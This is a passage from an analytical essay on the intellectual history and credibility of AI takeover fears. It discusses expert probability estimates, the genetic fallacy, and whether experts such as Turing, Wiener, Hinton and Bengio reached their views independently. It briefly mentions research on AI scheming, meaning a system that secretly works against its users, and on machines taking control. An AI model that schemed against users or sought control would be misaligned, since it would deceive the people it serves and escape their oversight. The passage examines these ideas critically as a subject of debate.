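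Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are only opinions collected from experts, unlike the measured frequency of heads in coin tosses. This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but not to treat the chance as zero. Governments have to act on similar opinions about wars and pandemics.

### Origins and truth

Even if Gebru and Torres were right about all the intellectual ancestors of the intelligence explosion argument, the argument could still be sound. Whether the gains from self-improvement run out depends on chips, experiments and algorithms, not on who first hoped they wouldn't. Likewise, Torres left the longtermist movement and may be angry with it, but that doesn't make the criticism false.

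The origins of a belief matter when people use agreement as evidence. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert is twice as likely to accept it if it is true, then each expert who reaches it independently doubles the odds in its favour. Ten such experts raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but if nine of them are repeating the tenth, the odds are only 2 to 1. Transformer reports that researchers who examined studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users, had a related concern that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and belonged to a close community that already expected AGI soon.

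It therefore matters whether well-known scientists came to fear AI on their own. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control, long before Yudkowsky or Bostrom was born. But he and Good had worked together, so their views may not have been independent. Wang quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), that as machines became more capable, their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". Wang also quotes the idea that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

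These warnings from Turing and Wiener make it less likely that the fear of losing control is merely a product of the Extropians or effective altruism. They are weaker evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion also has other origins, because Turing expected machines to improve by talking to one another, and the passages from Wiener don't describe machines that design better machines. A person could agree with both men and still expect the change to take a century.

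Geoffrey Hinton spent decades on neural networks before he became known for warning about them. Silva quotes him as saying in 2023 that AI could "replace us as the apex intelligence", and that this was a greater threat than bias and discrimination. His knowledge of the technology makes his opinion worth more than that of someone who has only read Bostrom. But by 2023 the argument had been in bestsellers and newspapers for years, so his agreement doesn't show that he reached it independently.

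Yoshua Bengio had already encountered the argument by 2015, when he doubted it, but in 2026 he put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues. The argument had changed little in substance by then, while AI systems had learned to write programs and carry out research. That is probably why he changed his mind, though his colleagues may also have influenced him.
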